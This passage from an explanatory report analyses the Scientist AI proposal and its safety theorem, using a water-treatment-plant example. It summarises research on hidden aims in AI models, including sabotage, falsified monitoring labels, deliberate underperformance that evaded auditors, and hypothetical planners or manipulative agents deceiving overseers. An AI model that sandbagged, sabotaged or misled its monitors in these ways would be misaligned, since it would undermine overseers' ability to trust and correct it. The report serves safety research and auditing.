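Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a sign of distortion that can be seen from outside, because the hidden preference had shifted the model's probabilities slightly in one direction even on unrelated prompts. But the method needs a clean earlier version of the model for comparison, and an auditor of Scientist AI might not have one, because Bengio and colleagues do not plan to start the Predictor from an existing language model. The method may also work unusually well here because the add-on resembles the mechanism that implanted the preferences, although the researchers report similar results in some other settings.

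### Misreporting and deliberate underperformance

In July 2026 Anthropic presented four case studies in which frontier models from several developers misbehaved, including by sabotaging code and falsifying labels used to monitor AI systems. The case studies show that such misbehavior occurs, but not how often.

Anthropic's researchers had already tested whether the company's pre-release audit would catch a saboteur. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to evade an audit, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who didn't know which versions were which classified all five correctly within two hours and judged each saboteur more than 97% likely to be trying to harm the company.

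The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. Individual conversations with the other two contained plain evidence, including statements of intent to sabotage, but the auditor's averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. An average error over the 1,000 entries of the river model would hide two bad entries in the same way.

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to catch because it looks like a lack of ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two deliberately performed below their ability on certain tests, and three were honest but had distracting quirks, such as a fondness for double negatives. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and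 examining the models' internal workings, the other team had classified one model correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing. The models that had learned to imitate a weaker model's outputs were the hardest to expose. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models (including five from a trial game) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates.

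In all of these games, the researchers had implanted the aim in the model themselves. *AuditBench* warns that an implanted aim may be easier to find than one that emerges diffusely in training. Taylor and colleagues think that a model that reasoned about its own underperformance could be easier to catch, or harder if it adapted to the auditors. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates tools for explaining models' behaviour, notes that it is unclear whether gains measured on implanted behaviours carry over to ones that arise naturally.

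Taylor and colleagues found that underperformance was easier to remove than to detect. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both underperforming models. It also improved some of the honest ones, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. Similarly, if the river model suddenly improved after the supplier saw one accurate measurement from a hot day, the managers couldn't tell whether the supplier had been withholding what it knew about blooms or had just learned about them. They would have a better model in either case, but they would have to wait for a hot day to take the measurement.

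## How is a predictor without goals supposed to break the circle?

Auditors can easily miss a hidden aim in a supplier that has already been trained, and the plant's managers learn little by asking the supplier whether it has one. Bengio's group wants to train the supplier in a way that makes an aim unlikely to arise. The managers would then have a reason to trust it before it answered any questions about the river.

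An AI system could acquire a goal by imitating people who have goals, by receiving rewards for the effects of its outputs, or by accident during training. The argument includes an answer to each of these possibilities.

### The argument in its 2025 form

In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues trace the danger of AI agents to their intelligence, their ability to act on the world and their goals. They claim that taking away any one of these would remove most of the risk of losing control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its only action is to output a probability, and the researchers try to design its training so that it does not develop goals.

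On this account, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to predict accurately has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its developers gave one category double weight.

Several features of the design are supposed to keep goals out. An agent that learns by trial and error can raise its reward by changing the world, whereas Scientist AI can improve its score only by adjusting its own parameters to fit a fixed set of records. Each question also has one correct answer, the posterior probability, so the system cannot choose among equally good answers based on their effects. This fails if a question is conditioned on something impossible, such as the outlet sensor reading both 0.5 and 2.0 at the same moment. The probability is then zero divided by zero and any answer satisfies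 the training objective, so a guardrail has to reject the question. Users can also ask about a hypothetical world in which nobody reads the answer, which removes the incentive to forecast an election in a way that sways it.

A theory of the river might fit the records perfectly and also contain instructions for deceiving the plant. Those instructions would make the theory longer, and ten extra bits cut its starting weight by a factor of 1,024. Instructions for elaborate deception would take many more than ten bits. The penalty applies to every extra clause, true or false, which is why it also counted against the algal bloom in the earlier example.

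This version of the argument covers the posterior in more detail than the network that approximates it, which could have goals that the posterior lacks. Fornasiere and colleagues describe training as a path between two harmless points. It starts from a network with random settings, which is very unlikely to have a persistent goal because pursuing one takes many coordinated choices, and it moves towards a target that has no goals either. A goal would have to appear during training, and the July 2026 paper tries to show that this is improbable.

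### Learning from people without imitating them

Most of the supplier's data would be text by people with goals of their own. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address this by sorting the records before training into facts and claims by particular sources. A 2025 web page by the Flat Earth Society is marked as the society's claim, which makes it a true record of what the society wrote.

Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text that calls the Earth flat. A model that learned to continue such text would repeat the claim, and each new page would make the problem worse. With the marks in place, the model only learns more about the people who write such pages.

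The marks alone would teach the supplier what people say, but the managers want to know what is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore add statements that nobody has observed, called latent variables. A companion model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain a record. If the record is a claim, one proposal must be that the claim is true. The Predictor gives each proposal a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well the proposals explain the data.

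Suppose, with invented figures, that the factory's consultants report a discharge below the legal limit, and that the Predictor starts with even odds on whether this is true. The consultants would write such a report 95% of the time if the claim were true and 80% of the time if it were false, so their report raises the probability only to 54%. An independent laboratory then reports the same thing. It would do so 90% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so the probability rises to 91%. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to favour explaining the consultants' text over copying it, because one latent statement about the discharge helps to explain both reports and any measurements downstream.

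The managers would use the form reserved for facts to ask for the probability that the discharge stayed below the limit, rather than asking what a consultant would write. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its training data show only what people say. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk given between the two papers, Bengio (2025) presented the marks and the latent statements as a partial solution. When a listener asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, he said that a latent statement might come to mean something other than what its words say. He had arguments against this but could not rule it out.

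### The posterior as a target

Training minimises a loss, J, which is zero when all the Predictor's answers equal the posterior and positive otherwise. The posterior meets Bengio and colleagues' definition of honesty because the starting belief and the records fully determine it.

As the Predictor approaches the posterior, confident falsehoods should also become rare. One of the failures they define is an answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. If the Predictor converges on the posterior for the questions users ask, the share of those questions where it fails this way shrinks towards zero. After any finite amount of training, some rare questions may still get overconfident answers.

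Bengio described the result in his talk as an asymmetry. Such a system might answer "unknown" to a question it could have worked out, but people could trust its confident answers, at least in the limit of unlimited data and computing power. Most questions about harm have no certain answer, so he proposed asking about the probability instead. Nobody can know today whether the chlorine will leave its band next week, but the records and the starting belief mathematically determine whether the posterior probability of a breach lies between 0.90 and 0.95. In the river example, the posterior probability of the bloom is less than 20%, and a well-trained Predictor should be confident about that.

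### Training that ignores what answers bring about

LawZero argues that training a model to please people teaches it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs. Rewarding accuracy can have the same effect. Suppose developers updated the supplier every month based on the accuracy of its river forecasts. A version whose reports persuaded the town to build a dam would score well, because a dammed river is easier to predict. Over many updates, training could favour such versions even though nobody had wanted a dam.

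The verbal form of consequence invariance forbids any training signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of its answers. Developers therefore may not choose between saved versions of the supplier by comparing their accuracy after release. They also have to exclude anticipated feedback, as Bengio stressed in his talk, because a system that modelled the effects of its own answers could learn to bias those answers without interacting with the real world. Developers can include later events in a larger dataset for a new training run, but those events cannot influence the current run.

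The rule still allows the Predictor to forecast the effects of its answers, which the guardrail requires. But some forecasts make themselves true. For example, the plant might publish the probability of a run on bottled water. A low figure would keep people calm, making the chance 10%, while a high figure would send them hurrying to the shops, making it 90%. Either 10% or 90% would be correct once published, so a Predictor that could choose between them could influence the town's behavior without ever being wrong.

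Bengio and colleagues prevent this by having the Predictor answer questions that fix the published figure in advance, such as how likely a run is if the plant publishes 10%, or if it publishes 90%. Each question has one answer. Separate software then decides which figure to release, using written criteria that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which studies how to handle several self-consistent answers, notes that under this design the surrounding software, not the Predictor, has to choose between them.

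### Shuffling the future

A training process could indirectly favour some outcomes even without an explicit reward for consequences, so Bengio and colleagues also define invariance mathematically. They start with every possible complete history of the world and their probabilities under the starting belief. A shuffle, written σ, rearranges these histories, and must do so without changing the past or the probability of any event under the starting belief.

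Suppose the plant is about to buy one of two pumps that differ only in the maker's name. A shuffle might swap each future in which the plant buys pump A with the matching future in which it buys pump B. If past records gave any reason to expect different outcomes from the two pumps, the swap would change the probabilities, so it would not be a permitted shuffle.

A Predictor Q is invariant if Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x) for every shuffle σ and every question, where x is the context and y is the statement in doubt. The training process is invariant if an update from σQ to σQ′ is as likely as an update from Q to Q′, where σQ is the shuffled twin of Q. A training signal that favoured answers leading the managers to buy pump A would fail this test, because the twin's answers would lead them to buy pump B and would get a different score.

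The posterior is invariant, and the proof takes one line. A shuffle leaves the records D_n alone and preserves the starting belief P_0, so

P_n(σy | σx) = P_0(σy, σx, D_n) / P_0(σx, D_n) = P_0(y, x, D_n) / P_0(x, D_n) = P_n(y | x).

A newly initialised network will almost certainly not be invariant, because its random errors will bias it towards one pump or the other. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to the training process, which must not add a bias of its own, and not to each Predictor produced during training.

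### A predictor that cannot steer a random walk

To show what invariance prevents, Bengio and colleagues use a counter that starts at a whole number and moves up or down by one at each step. The Predictor announces the probability that the next step will be up, and any announcement between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability. An announcement below 1/4 sets the probability to 1/4, and one above 3/4 sets it to 3/4. Every announcement within the range is therefore perfectly accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't stop the Predictor from steering the counter up or down.

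A Predictor steering the counter to +10 would announce a 3/4 chance of an up-step whenever the counter was below 10 and a 1/4 chance whenever it was above. The counter would drift towards 10 from either side and then hover around it. A shuffle that swaps up and down reverses the random events behind both the steps and the announcements. The starting belief treats the mirrored world as equally probable, so an invariant Predictor must give an up-step at +5 the same probability as a down-step at −5. If it announces 3/4 at +5, it must announce 1/4 at −5, which pushes the counter down, away from +10. It must pull towards −10 at each mirrored position as strongly as it pulls towards +10 at the original one, so it cannot bring the counter to +10 from every starting point.

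The protection has gaps. A Predictor that always pushed the counter back to zero would pass the test, because zero is its own mirror image. The symmetry also depends on the starting belief treating high and low announcements alike. In a second version, the counter runs around a ring, like the hours on a clock, from a position chosen at random after the Predictor is deployed. Every position then looks like every other, so an invariant Predictor cannot steer towards any of them. In a real case, how far invariance protects against steering depends on how many such symmetries exist and how many of them the Predictor's questions can express. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

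### The safety bound

Invariance removes any direct pressure towards a goal, but training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The main theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the probability of this.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail in place raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with its never answering. The probabilities of harm in both cases come from the posterior.

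They then sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss J. Comparing Predictors of similar loss matters because training moves towards low loss. If dangerous Predictors were rare overall but common among the accurate ones, training would lead straight to them. The theorem uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at initialisation, before training has begun.
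- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band.

At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell.

In each band, the share of dangerous Predictors was at most R_shell at initialisation, and training has multiplied it by at most C_bad, so it is now at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is the average of these shares, weighted by how likely training is to be in each band. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the overall probability is also at most C_bad × R_shell. The proof also assumes that training never reaches Predictors that had no chance of appearing at initialisation.

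With invented numbers, suppose that at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, so R_shell is 10⁻⁹, and that training can raise this share 1,000-fold. The bound is then 1,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. If training could raise the share by a factor of 10⁸, the bound would be 0.1, which is too high to be reassuring. A factor that large would require dangerous Predictors to share some feature that training favours. For instance, networks whose predictions understate hazards might also have smoother loss surfaces, and the optimiser might drift towards smooth surfaces for reasons unrelated to hazards.

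Bengio and colleagues do not calculate either quantity for a real system, and they say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They point out that testers could refute a claimed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous Predictors within one band, but that failing to find any would not confirm it. For the rest of their case, they give reasons to expect both quantities to be small.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

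In his talk, Bengio used the board game Go to illustrate this rarity. Perhaps one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and a player has to find about 100 such moves. Someone moving at random would do so with a probability of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio argued that a Predictor would need a similarly long run of errors, each with the right effect, to bring about an outcome in the world that humans were resisting.

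The 2026 paper has a more relevant example, in which a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot and the harm is severe damage to many initially healthy users. In the example, this harm requires the guardrail to let through 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users, and 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that the figures are illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

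An appendix uses a geometric argument in place of independence. It represents a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one direction for every question the Predictor can answer. A particular harm depends on errors in only a few of those directions. If arrows of a given length pointed every way equally often, the m harmful directions, out of d in total, would on average account for m/d of an arrow's squared length. The chance of greatly exceeding that average falls exponentially as d grows. With invented figures of a million directions, 100 of them harmful, the average share is 0.01%, and by the appendix's formula the chance of a share of 1% or more is below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰.

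Training could increase so small a share enormously and still leave it negligible. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of the increase to be of the order of m, because no signal points towards the harmful directions and only accidental correlations remain. If the natural logarithm were 100, training would multiply the share by about 10⁴³, but the share would still be below 10⁻⁷⁷⁰⁰. The calculation would fail if errors in the harmful directions hardly affected the loss, because dangerous Predictors could then be common within a band.

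The paper also includes a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and using it with the guardrail becomes as safe as using the posterior with the guardrail. This result needs no assumption about how training moves through the bands, but it doesn't cover a Predictor whose training stopped early. Both results also assume that the guardrail is adequate when it runs on the exact posterior. This is not guaranteed, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add too much.

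### What would break the circle

The arrangement at the plant became circular when the evidence for trusting the supplier came from the supplier. The argument by Bengio and colleagues relies instead on the training objective, the update rule, the choice of records, the starting belief and some mathematics about rare patterns. People can examine all of these without asking the supplier anything, even before it exists. If the examination satisfies them, their trust rests on their own judgement of the procedure, and they do not need another AI to certify the supplier.

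The managers would have reason to believe that the supplier's errors serve no aim of its own. The chemists testing the river model would not have to worry that the supplier had placed its errors where nobody was likely to look. The managers could also assume that no such aim had distorted the supplier's estimate of its own error, but they could not conclude that the model or the estimate was accurate.

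The theorem also applies to a Predictor that answers questions behind a guardrail, and to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. It doesn't cover a complete river model, because a single false entry could be enough to do the damage. The argument would protect the plant better if the supplier answered many separate questions about the river, but the managers would then lose the advantage of a single model that the verifier can explore.

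LawZero (2026), announcing the paper, described it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The managers' confidence in those assumptions would matter far more than the size of the bound. Suppose the bound is one in a million and they are 90% sure that the assumptions hold. If the assumptions fail, they think there is a 10% chance that the supplier has a hidden aim. Their overall estimate of the chance of a hidden aim should then be about 1%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the assumptions fail. Replacing one in a million with 10⁻⁷⁷⁰⁰ would leave that estimate at about 1%, whereas becoming 99% sure of the assumptions would cut it to about 0.1%.

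One of those premises is that the developers trained the supplier as they say they did. The argument would no longer apply if they had added even one round of training on users' approval, and the supplier's answers might look no different. To check this, the managers would need records of the training run or an inspector who had watched it.

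## Does the argument from the absence of goals hold?

Even if an inspector watched the whole training run and confirmed that the developers followed the procedure of Bengio and colleagues exactly, the managers would still have to decide whether that procedure produces a supplier without goals. Most of the reasons to doubt that it does are older than Scientist AI. Researchers have long discussed "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, and several of their worries also apply here.

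### Could a predictor learn to plan?

In April 2026 Bengio told the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that earlier work on oracles assumed developers would reward an oracle whenever its forecasts came true. Such an oracle could gain by giving a false answer today if that persuaded people to give it more computing power or made the world easier to predict. Scientist AI trains only on past records, so its training offers no such reward.

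That removes one route to planning, but critics of oracles describe another. To predict well, a predictor has to make choices, such as which records to weigh, which line of reasoning to follow and when to stop. Training favours networks that make these choices skilfully, and harder questions favour more general skill. A network that is good at finding means to an end within a calculation might apply the same skill to the outside world once it could act there, for instance by taking over more computers to finish the calculation. If it gave the expected answers throughout training, training would not penalise this tendency.

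The usual reply is that training is unlikely to produce a hidden planner, because it changes a network in small steps that each tend to improve the fit to the data. A half-formed planner would sometimes mistake training for real use and skew an answer to influence someone. The answer would be less accurate, and the next step would weaken whatever had produced it. A planner that never made this mistake would have to appear almost complete. Also, countless networks would behave well in training and then do something else, such as returning 0.5 for every question. The records are no more evidence for a network that then manipulates people than for any of the others.

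Bengio and colleagues accept that a planner could arise inside the network. They reply that, whatever the source of the errors, serious harm requires many errors that fit together, and that such patterns are rare among equally accurate Predictors.

This counting argument is weaker against a planner than it looks. The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ in the mental-health chatbot example came from treating 10,000 mistakes as separate accidents, although the theorem itself does not assume this. A planner's mistakes would share one cause. If one in a million Predictors of a given accuracy contained a mechanism that sought the harm, that mechanism would produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the share of dangerous Predictors would be at least one in a million, however many mistakes the harm required.

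The answer depends on how rare such mechanisms are and whether training makes them more common. Bengio and colleagues name capability and coherence among the features through which training could accidentally favour dangerous Predictors. Skill at planning may be another. The Explainer already has to search for useful explanations, and a system that searches well has most of what a planner needs except a goal in the world. Training on fixed records plausibly would not supply that goal, but this depends on how networks develop, which the geometry of rare patterns cannot settle.

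### Goals in the surrounding software

Goals could also enter through the code around the Predictor. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the next stage of his programme is an agent that would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal without causing harm. The same method could choose experiments by estimating how informative each would be. At the plant, such a system might prompt operators to vary the dose on a warm day to see how the water responds, and it would then be acting on the world.

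Some readers doubt that a system without this freedom could compete. The Effective Altruism Forum carries a summary of the interview, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026). One commenter, Linch, compares an AI that tells a soldier where to aim with an AI that simply shoots, and expects the second to win. Another, MichaelDickens, expects many people to ask a Scientist AI how to build a more dangerous system without first asking whether they should. Neither examines the safety theorem, which appeared two months later, but their comments bear on the plant because a developer under competitive pressure has a reason to add the kinds of training that the argument rules out.

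Bengio and colleagues want all such goals written in code that people can audit. If a learned component chooses which databases to search or which tools to run, they want its success measured by how much it improves the fit to the posterior, not by its effects on the world. Their theorem does not cover the safety of agents built this way. The managers therefore need to know whether the river model comes from the Predictor alone or from a larger system that runs its own experiments.

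### Knowledge that never reaches words

Marking facts and claims differently only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network may still contain information that its answers do not reflect. Bengio and colleagues add a further safeguard, in which the Explainer proposes the considerations behind an answer and the Predictor's probabilities for those considerations determine the answer.

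Suppose the supplier puts the chance of a breach on Thursday at 2%. It explains that heavy rain on Wednesday has a 70% chance, and that the chance of a breach is 20% after heavy rain and 1% otherwise. These figures imply a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 14%. Training penalises the mismatch, so a reassuring explanation that does not support its conclusion reduces the Predictor's accuracy. But this safeguard applies only when the Explainer takes part. The design also allows the Predictor to answer directly, without listing any considerations.

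Bengio and colleagues concede that the network could still hold beliefs it cannot express as statements. Their definition of overconfidence does not count this as a failure, because a Predictor that gives a vaguer answer than it has worked out internally has not claimed too much. At the plant, the network might have picked up a pattern of sunlight and turbidity that precedes high chlorine demand without connecting it to the word "bloom". A model that the supplier wrote out in words and formulas would then omit the pattern without any dishonesty.

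Words could also drift from their ordinary meanings. Bengio and colleagues expect the mass of connected evidence to prevent this, and they propose ways to check. Testers would put the same claim to the Predictor as a fact and as something a source said, reword it, translate it, and ask about its negation. If the Predictor gave 70% to "the organic load will exceed 5 milligrams per litre tomorrow" and 60% to its negation, at least one answer would be wrong, because the two should add up to 100%. These tests can expose a meaning that changes between phrasings, but not one that is consistently wrong. If every turbidity record came from one badly calibrated sensor, "turbidity" might come to mean that sensor's reading in every language and every rewording.

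This problem is manageable for the river because chemists can check the supplier's statements against laboratory measurements. They have no comparable way to check statements about what the factory's owners intend.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can make it come true, as in the example of the run on bottled water. For a single forecast, asking questions that fix the published figure in advance largely answers the objection, because the Predictor then has nothing to choose.

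A published river model raises a harder version of the problem. Suppose an upstream factory reads it and discharges more when the river seems able to take more waste. Without a published figure, the peak chlorine demand would be 2 milligrams per litre. The factory's extra discharge raises the real peak by half a milligram for every milligram the published peak is below 3. If the plant publishes 2, the real peak becomes 2.5, but if it publishes 2.33, the figure is correct because the real peak is also 2.33.

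Sometimes no figure is correct. The factory might discharge heavily if the published peak is below 2.5, raising the real peak to 3, and hold back otherwise, leaving it at 2. In such cases Bengio and colleagues let the software release the figure that comes closest to being consistent. Here that is 2.5, which is wrong by 0.5.

The plant would publish all 1,000 entries of the model together, and the factory, the town and the dosing AI might each react to different ones. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues define covers the release of one number at a time. To extend it, someone would have to ask what the river would be like if the plant released this whole model, and ask again for every revision. The problem can arise even if the supplier has no aim. The managers could reduce it by certifying the plant for any peak between 2 and 3.

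### Manipulative agents inside the posterior

The objections so far concern the network, but another concerns the posterior it is supposed to approach. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered an ideal predictor that gives more weight to shorter computer programs, and argued that some of the short programs could be hostile.

A short program can generate a universe from simple laws, and some of these universes might contain intelligent beings. The beings might work out that people elsewhere rely on predictions made by weighting programs in this way. They could make some output of their universe match those people's records exactly until an important moment, then diverge to serve their own ends. An accurate program for the real world has to specify where in that world the records come from. The beings can work out for themselves which records matter, so their program may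 be as short as the accurate one, or shorter.

Scientist AI's prior also favours short theories, which is meant to exclude theories that contain instructions for deceiving people. Christiano's argument undermines that protection, because a short theory can leave out those instructions and still describe simple laws that give rise to someone who thinks of the deception.

How much this matters would depend on the difference in length between the accurate and manipulative programs. Both fit the past records equally well, so the records never change their relative weight. Suppose the accurate programs put the chance of a breach at 5% and the manipulative one puts it at zero. If the manipulative program is ten bits longer, it has about a thousandth of the weight, and the weighted average falls only from 5% to 4.995%. A program with so little weight can cause a false alarm but cannot hide a danger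 that the others predict. If the manipulative program is ten bits shorter, it has nearly all the weight, and the average falls to about 0.005%. Nobody knows how to calculate which program would be shorter.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain theories about malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If such a theory came to dominate, they expect people to find it by asking the Predictor to explain the data. They also expect the guardrail to become more cautious, because a theory that includes a malicious agent predicts the harm the agent would do.

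This works for an agent that the theory describes, such as a hacker who alters the plant's logs. It does not work for Christiano's agents, who produce the theory's predictions. They would predict a low risk of a breach to mislead the managers, so the guardrail would become less cautious. Asking for explanations might not help either, if the theory's statements about rain and algae never mentioned the agents.

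The paper also requires every future event to follow a causal mechanism that already governed some past event. This gives partial protection. It rules out a theory that switches to new laws on a chosen date, but not a mechanism with a clause that no recorded event has triggered. The true theory of the river has such a clause, for blooms above 22 °C.

If manipulative theories did dominate, the safety theorem could not reveal this, because the theorem measures danger with the same posterior. The objection remains open, though it is a remote worry for a supplier that models one river, since no real network could simulate a universe with a civilisation in it. It matters more in the limit of unlimited computing power, where Bengio and colleagues place their simpler fallback result, which relies on the Predictor reaching the posterior.

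### What the theorem takes for granted

The bound C_bad × R_shell follows in a few lines from the assumption that training raises the share of dangerous Predictors in any band by at most a factor of C_bad. Bengio and colleagues list this assumption as a requirement and do not derive it from the training method. It requires only that C_bad be finite, so C_bad could be so large that the bound gives no useful limit.

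Adding noise to training might weaken the accidental correlations that could make C_bad large. In April, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that noise was one of the properties of training that would yield the guarantees. The July paper is more cautious and leaves the effect of noise on C_bad to further theory and experiment.

Anyone who can read the training code can check that it contains no explicit reward for consequences. The mathematical property, consequence invariance, is much harder to check, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as difficult to test or certify from a system's behaviour alone. A tester would first need a shuffle that swaps two futures and leaves everything else equally probable. Such a shuffle exists for the two pumps that differ only in the maker's name, but real alternatives are seldom so alike.

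Even with such a pair, one Predictor that favours pump A proves little, because a network's random errors will favour one pump or the other. The tester would have to train many networks from scratch and see whether they favour the same pump. If a flawed process favoured pump A in 60% of runs instead of 50%, the tester would need about 200 runs for an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. That many runs would be prohibitively expensive with a large model.

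Bengio and colleagues would prefer to build the property in. They sketch a training objective with one part for explaining past records and another for forecasting, in which errors in the forecasts could not alter the explanations. They have not yet worked out whether this objective satisfies their formal definition.

The theorem measures danger by the posterior, so a Predictor that is dangerous in the real world can count as safe. Suppose a breach has a 1% chance if the plant ignores the supplier's figures. If the plant uses them, the chance is 50% if blooms are real and 1% if they are not. The posterior probability that blooms are real is 11%, so the overall chance of a breach under the posterior is 0.11 × 50% + 0.89 × 1%, or about 6.4%. The rise from 1% to 6.4% is 1.9 in log-odds, so this Predictor would count as safe under a limit of 2. If blooms are real, the rise is 4.6, more than twice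 the limit.

The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, engineered data or deliberate misuse, and it applies to only one Predictor at a time. Suppose one Predictor models the river and another models the town's water use, and each takes the other's forecasts as input. An error in the river forecast could pass into the water-use forecast and return to the river forecast larger. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether two Predictors that are safe separately remain safe together.

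### A test that could refute the theorem's premise

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to check whether dangerous Predictors are as rare as they believe. Researchers would create many Predictors from independent random starting points, train some of them, and sort them all into narrow bands by loss. They would then search each band for dangerous Predictors, focusing on the bands where training tends to end up. If they found many in one band, R_shell could not be small.

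A search that found no dangerous Predictors would show much less. Researchers would have to draw about three billion Predictors at random from a band, and find none dangerous, to support a claim that at most one in a billion is dangerous. The same statistical rule required three million clean decisions at the plant. An adversarial search is more likely to find dangerous examples, but it doesn't measure what share of the band they make up.

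The most important bands contain the accurate Predictors that developers would want to use, and they are also the hardest to sample. R_shell concerns networks before training, whose random settings almost never fall in those bands. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics, where researchers face a similar problem in sampling rare states of a given energy. One option is to add noise to each training step so that the network keeps moving among settings instead of settling on one.

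Whoever ran the test would also need to decide which Predictors were dangerous, but the definition of danger depends on a posterior that nobody can calculate for a real system. They might begin with an artificial world small enough to calculate the posterior exactly, or use a simpler stand-in for danger, such as understating the risk on a fixed list of questions.

Researchers could also use a stand-in to test C_bad. They would compare Predictors with the same loss and check whether information available to training, such as gradient size or the curvature of the loss surface, distinguishes the dangerous ones. If it does, training could concentrate on them by accident.

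### Results from a trained prototype

The July 2026 paper reports no experiments. When Bengio spoke to 80,000 Hours three months earlier, a working prototype was still at the planning stage. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for more. Bengio thought that hundreds of millions of dollars would pay for a proof of concept, while a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions.

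He described two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch, using the new objective and the marked data, and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they would continue training an existing model with the new objective. He expects deceptive behaviour to decline during this further training, and hopes to show that ability does not decline.

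In early trials, most of the openly available models the group tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after even a little further training on anything. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. A lower score after training with the new objective would therefore not show that the objective reduces ability.

Good results would support the design without testing the theorem's main premises. Bengio acknowledges that the guarantees do not apply to a model that starts from an existing one, and such a model might keep aims it had already acquired. A small model trained from scratch would fit the theory better, but it might be too weak to plan at all, so good results from it would be little evidence about a larger one. Neither experiment could confirm that dangerous Predictors are as rare as one in a billion.

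### One wrong entry in an exported model

The theorem does not cover a finished river model, because a single false entry could do the damage that otherwise takes many coordinated errors. The following estimate of how badly the bound would fail is this report's inference from the theorem's conditions, and Bengio and colleagues do not make it.

In the geometric picture, where an arrow represents a Predictor's errors, the chance that enough of its length lay along 100 harmful directions out of a million was below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰. Suppose instead that an error of ordinary size in a single entry is enough to invalidate the certificate if it is in the unsafe direction. In a space with so many directions, the errors along any one of them follow a bell curve, so about 16% of Predictors would have an error of at least one standard deviation in the unsafe direction. If there were 20 such entries with independent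 errors, about 97% of Predictors would have such an error in at least one of them.

An ordinary error could easily be large enough. In the earlier calculation of the plant's risk, an error of one in a million per decision pushed the real bound above the managers' target of 0.1%. Almost all of these Predictors would be dangerous by accident, without having any aim, but the theorem counts Predictors by the harm they would do, whatever the cause. With R_shell at 16% or 97%, the bound would be useless even if training did not raise the share.

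The guardrail would not restore the protection. It checks each answer separately when the Predictor answers questions one at a time, but when the supplier exports a model, it checks only once, before release, using a harm estimate from the same Predictor. A single low estimate would let a faulty model through.

The inference is limited in three ways. First, not every entry is critical, and some would cause harm only if the error were very large, a case the theorem covers. Second, a Predictor that answers separate questions can also repeat a mistake, since one wrong belief about blooms would affect its answers for every hot afternoon. The two roles therefore differ only in degree. Third, an exported model has the advantage that people can examine it entry by entry and correct a mistake once for every use.

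Exporting the model also discards some of the uncertainty that the supplier would express. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it is essentially impossible to write a formal definition of harm for matters that involve people and society. He considers the Predictor's use of natural language a strength of his approach, along with its hedging when a statement has several meanings. A formal verifier needs a precise specification and model, so someone has to settle those ambiguities before the proof begins.

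The argument still gives a reason to expect that the supplier had no goal that led it to choose the wrong entry. But even without such a goal, an error in a critical entry might, about half the time, make the plant look safer than it is. Using ranges instead of single numbers would help only if the ranges contained the true values, and a supplier whose records include no hot days may make them too narrow.

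## How do honest errors in the model reach the certificate unnoticed?

A supplier without goals can still get the river wrong, and the verifier may be unable to catch the mistake. Imagine two rivers, one with algal blooms on hot days and one without. Their records are identical because every recorded summer was cool, so an honest supplier delivers the same model for both. The verifier then receives the same model, specification and dosing AI for both plants, and issues them the same certificate. One certificate is wrong, but the verifier received nothing that would let it determine which.

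Several kinds of honest error pass all three of the simpler checks that the managers could run before the proof begins. A computer can confirm that the model runs, that its probabilities add up to 1 and that it reproduces the records.

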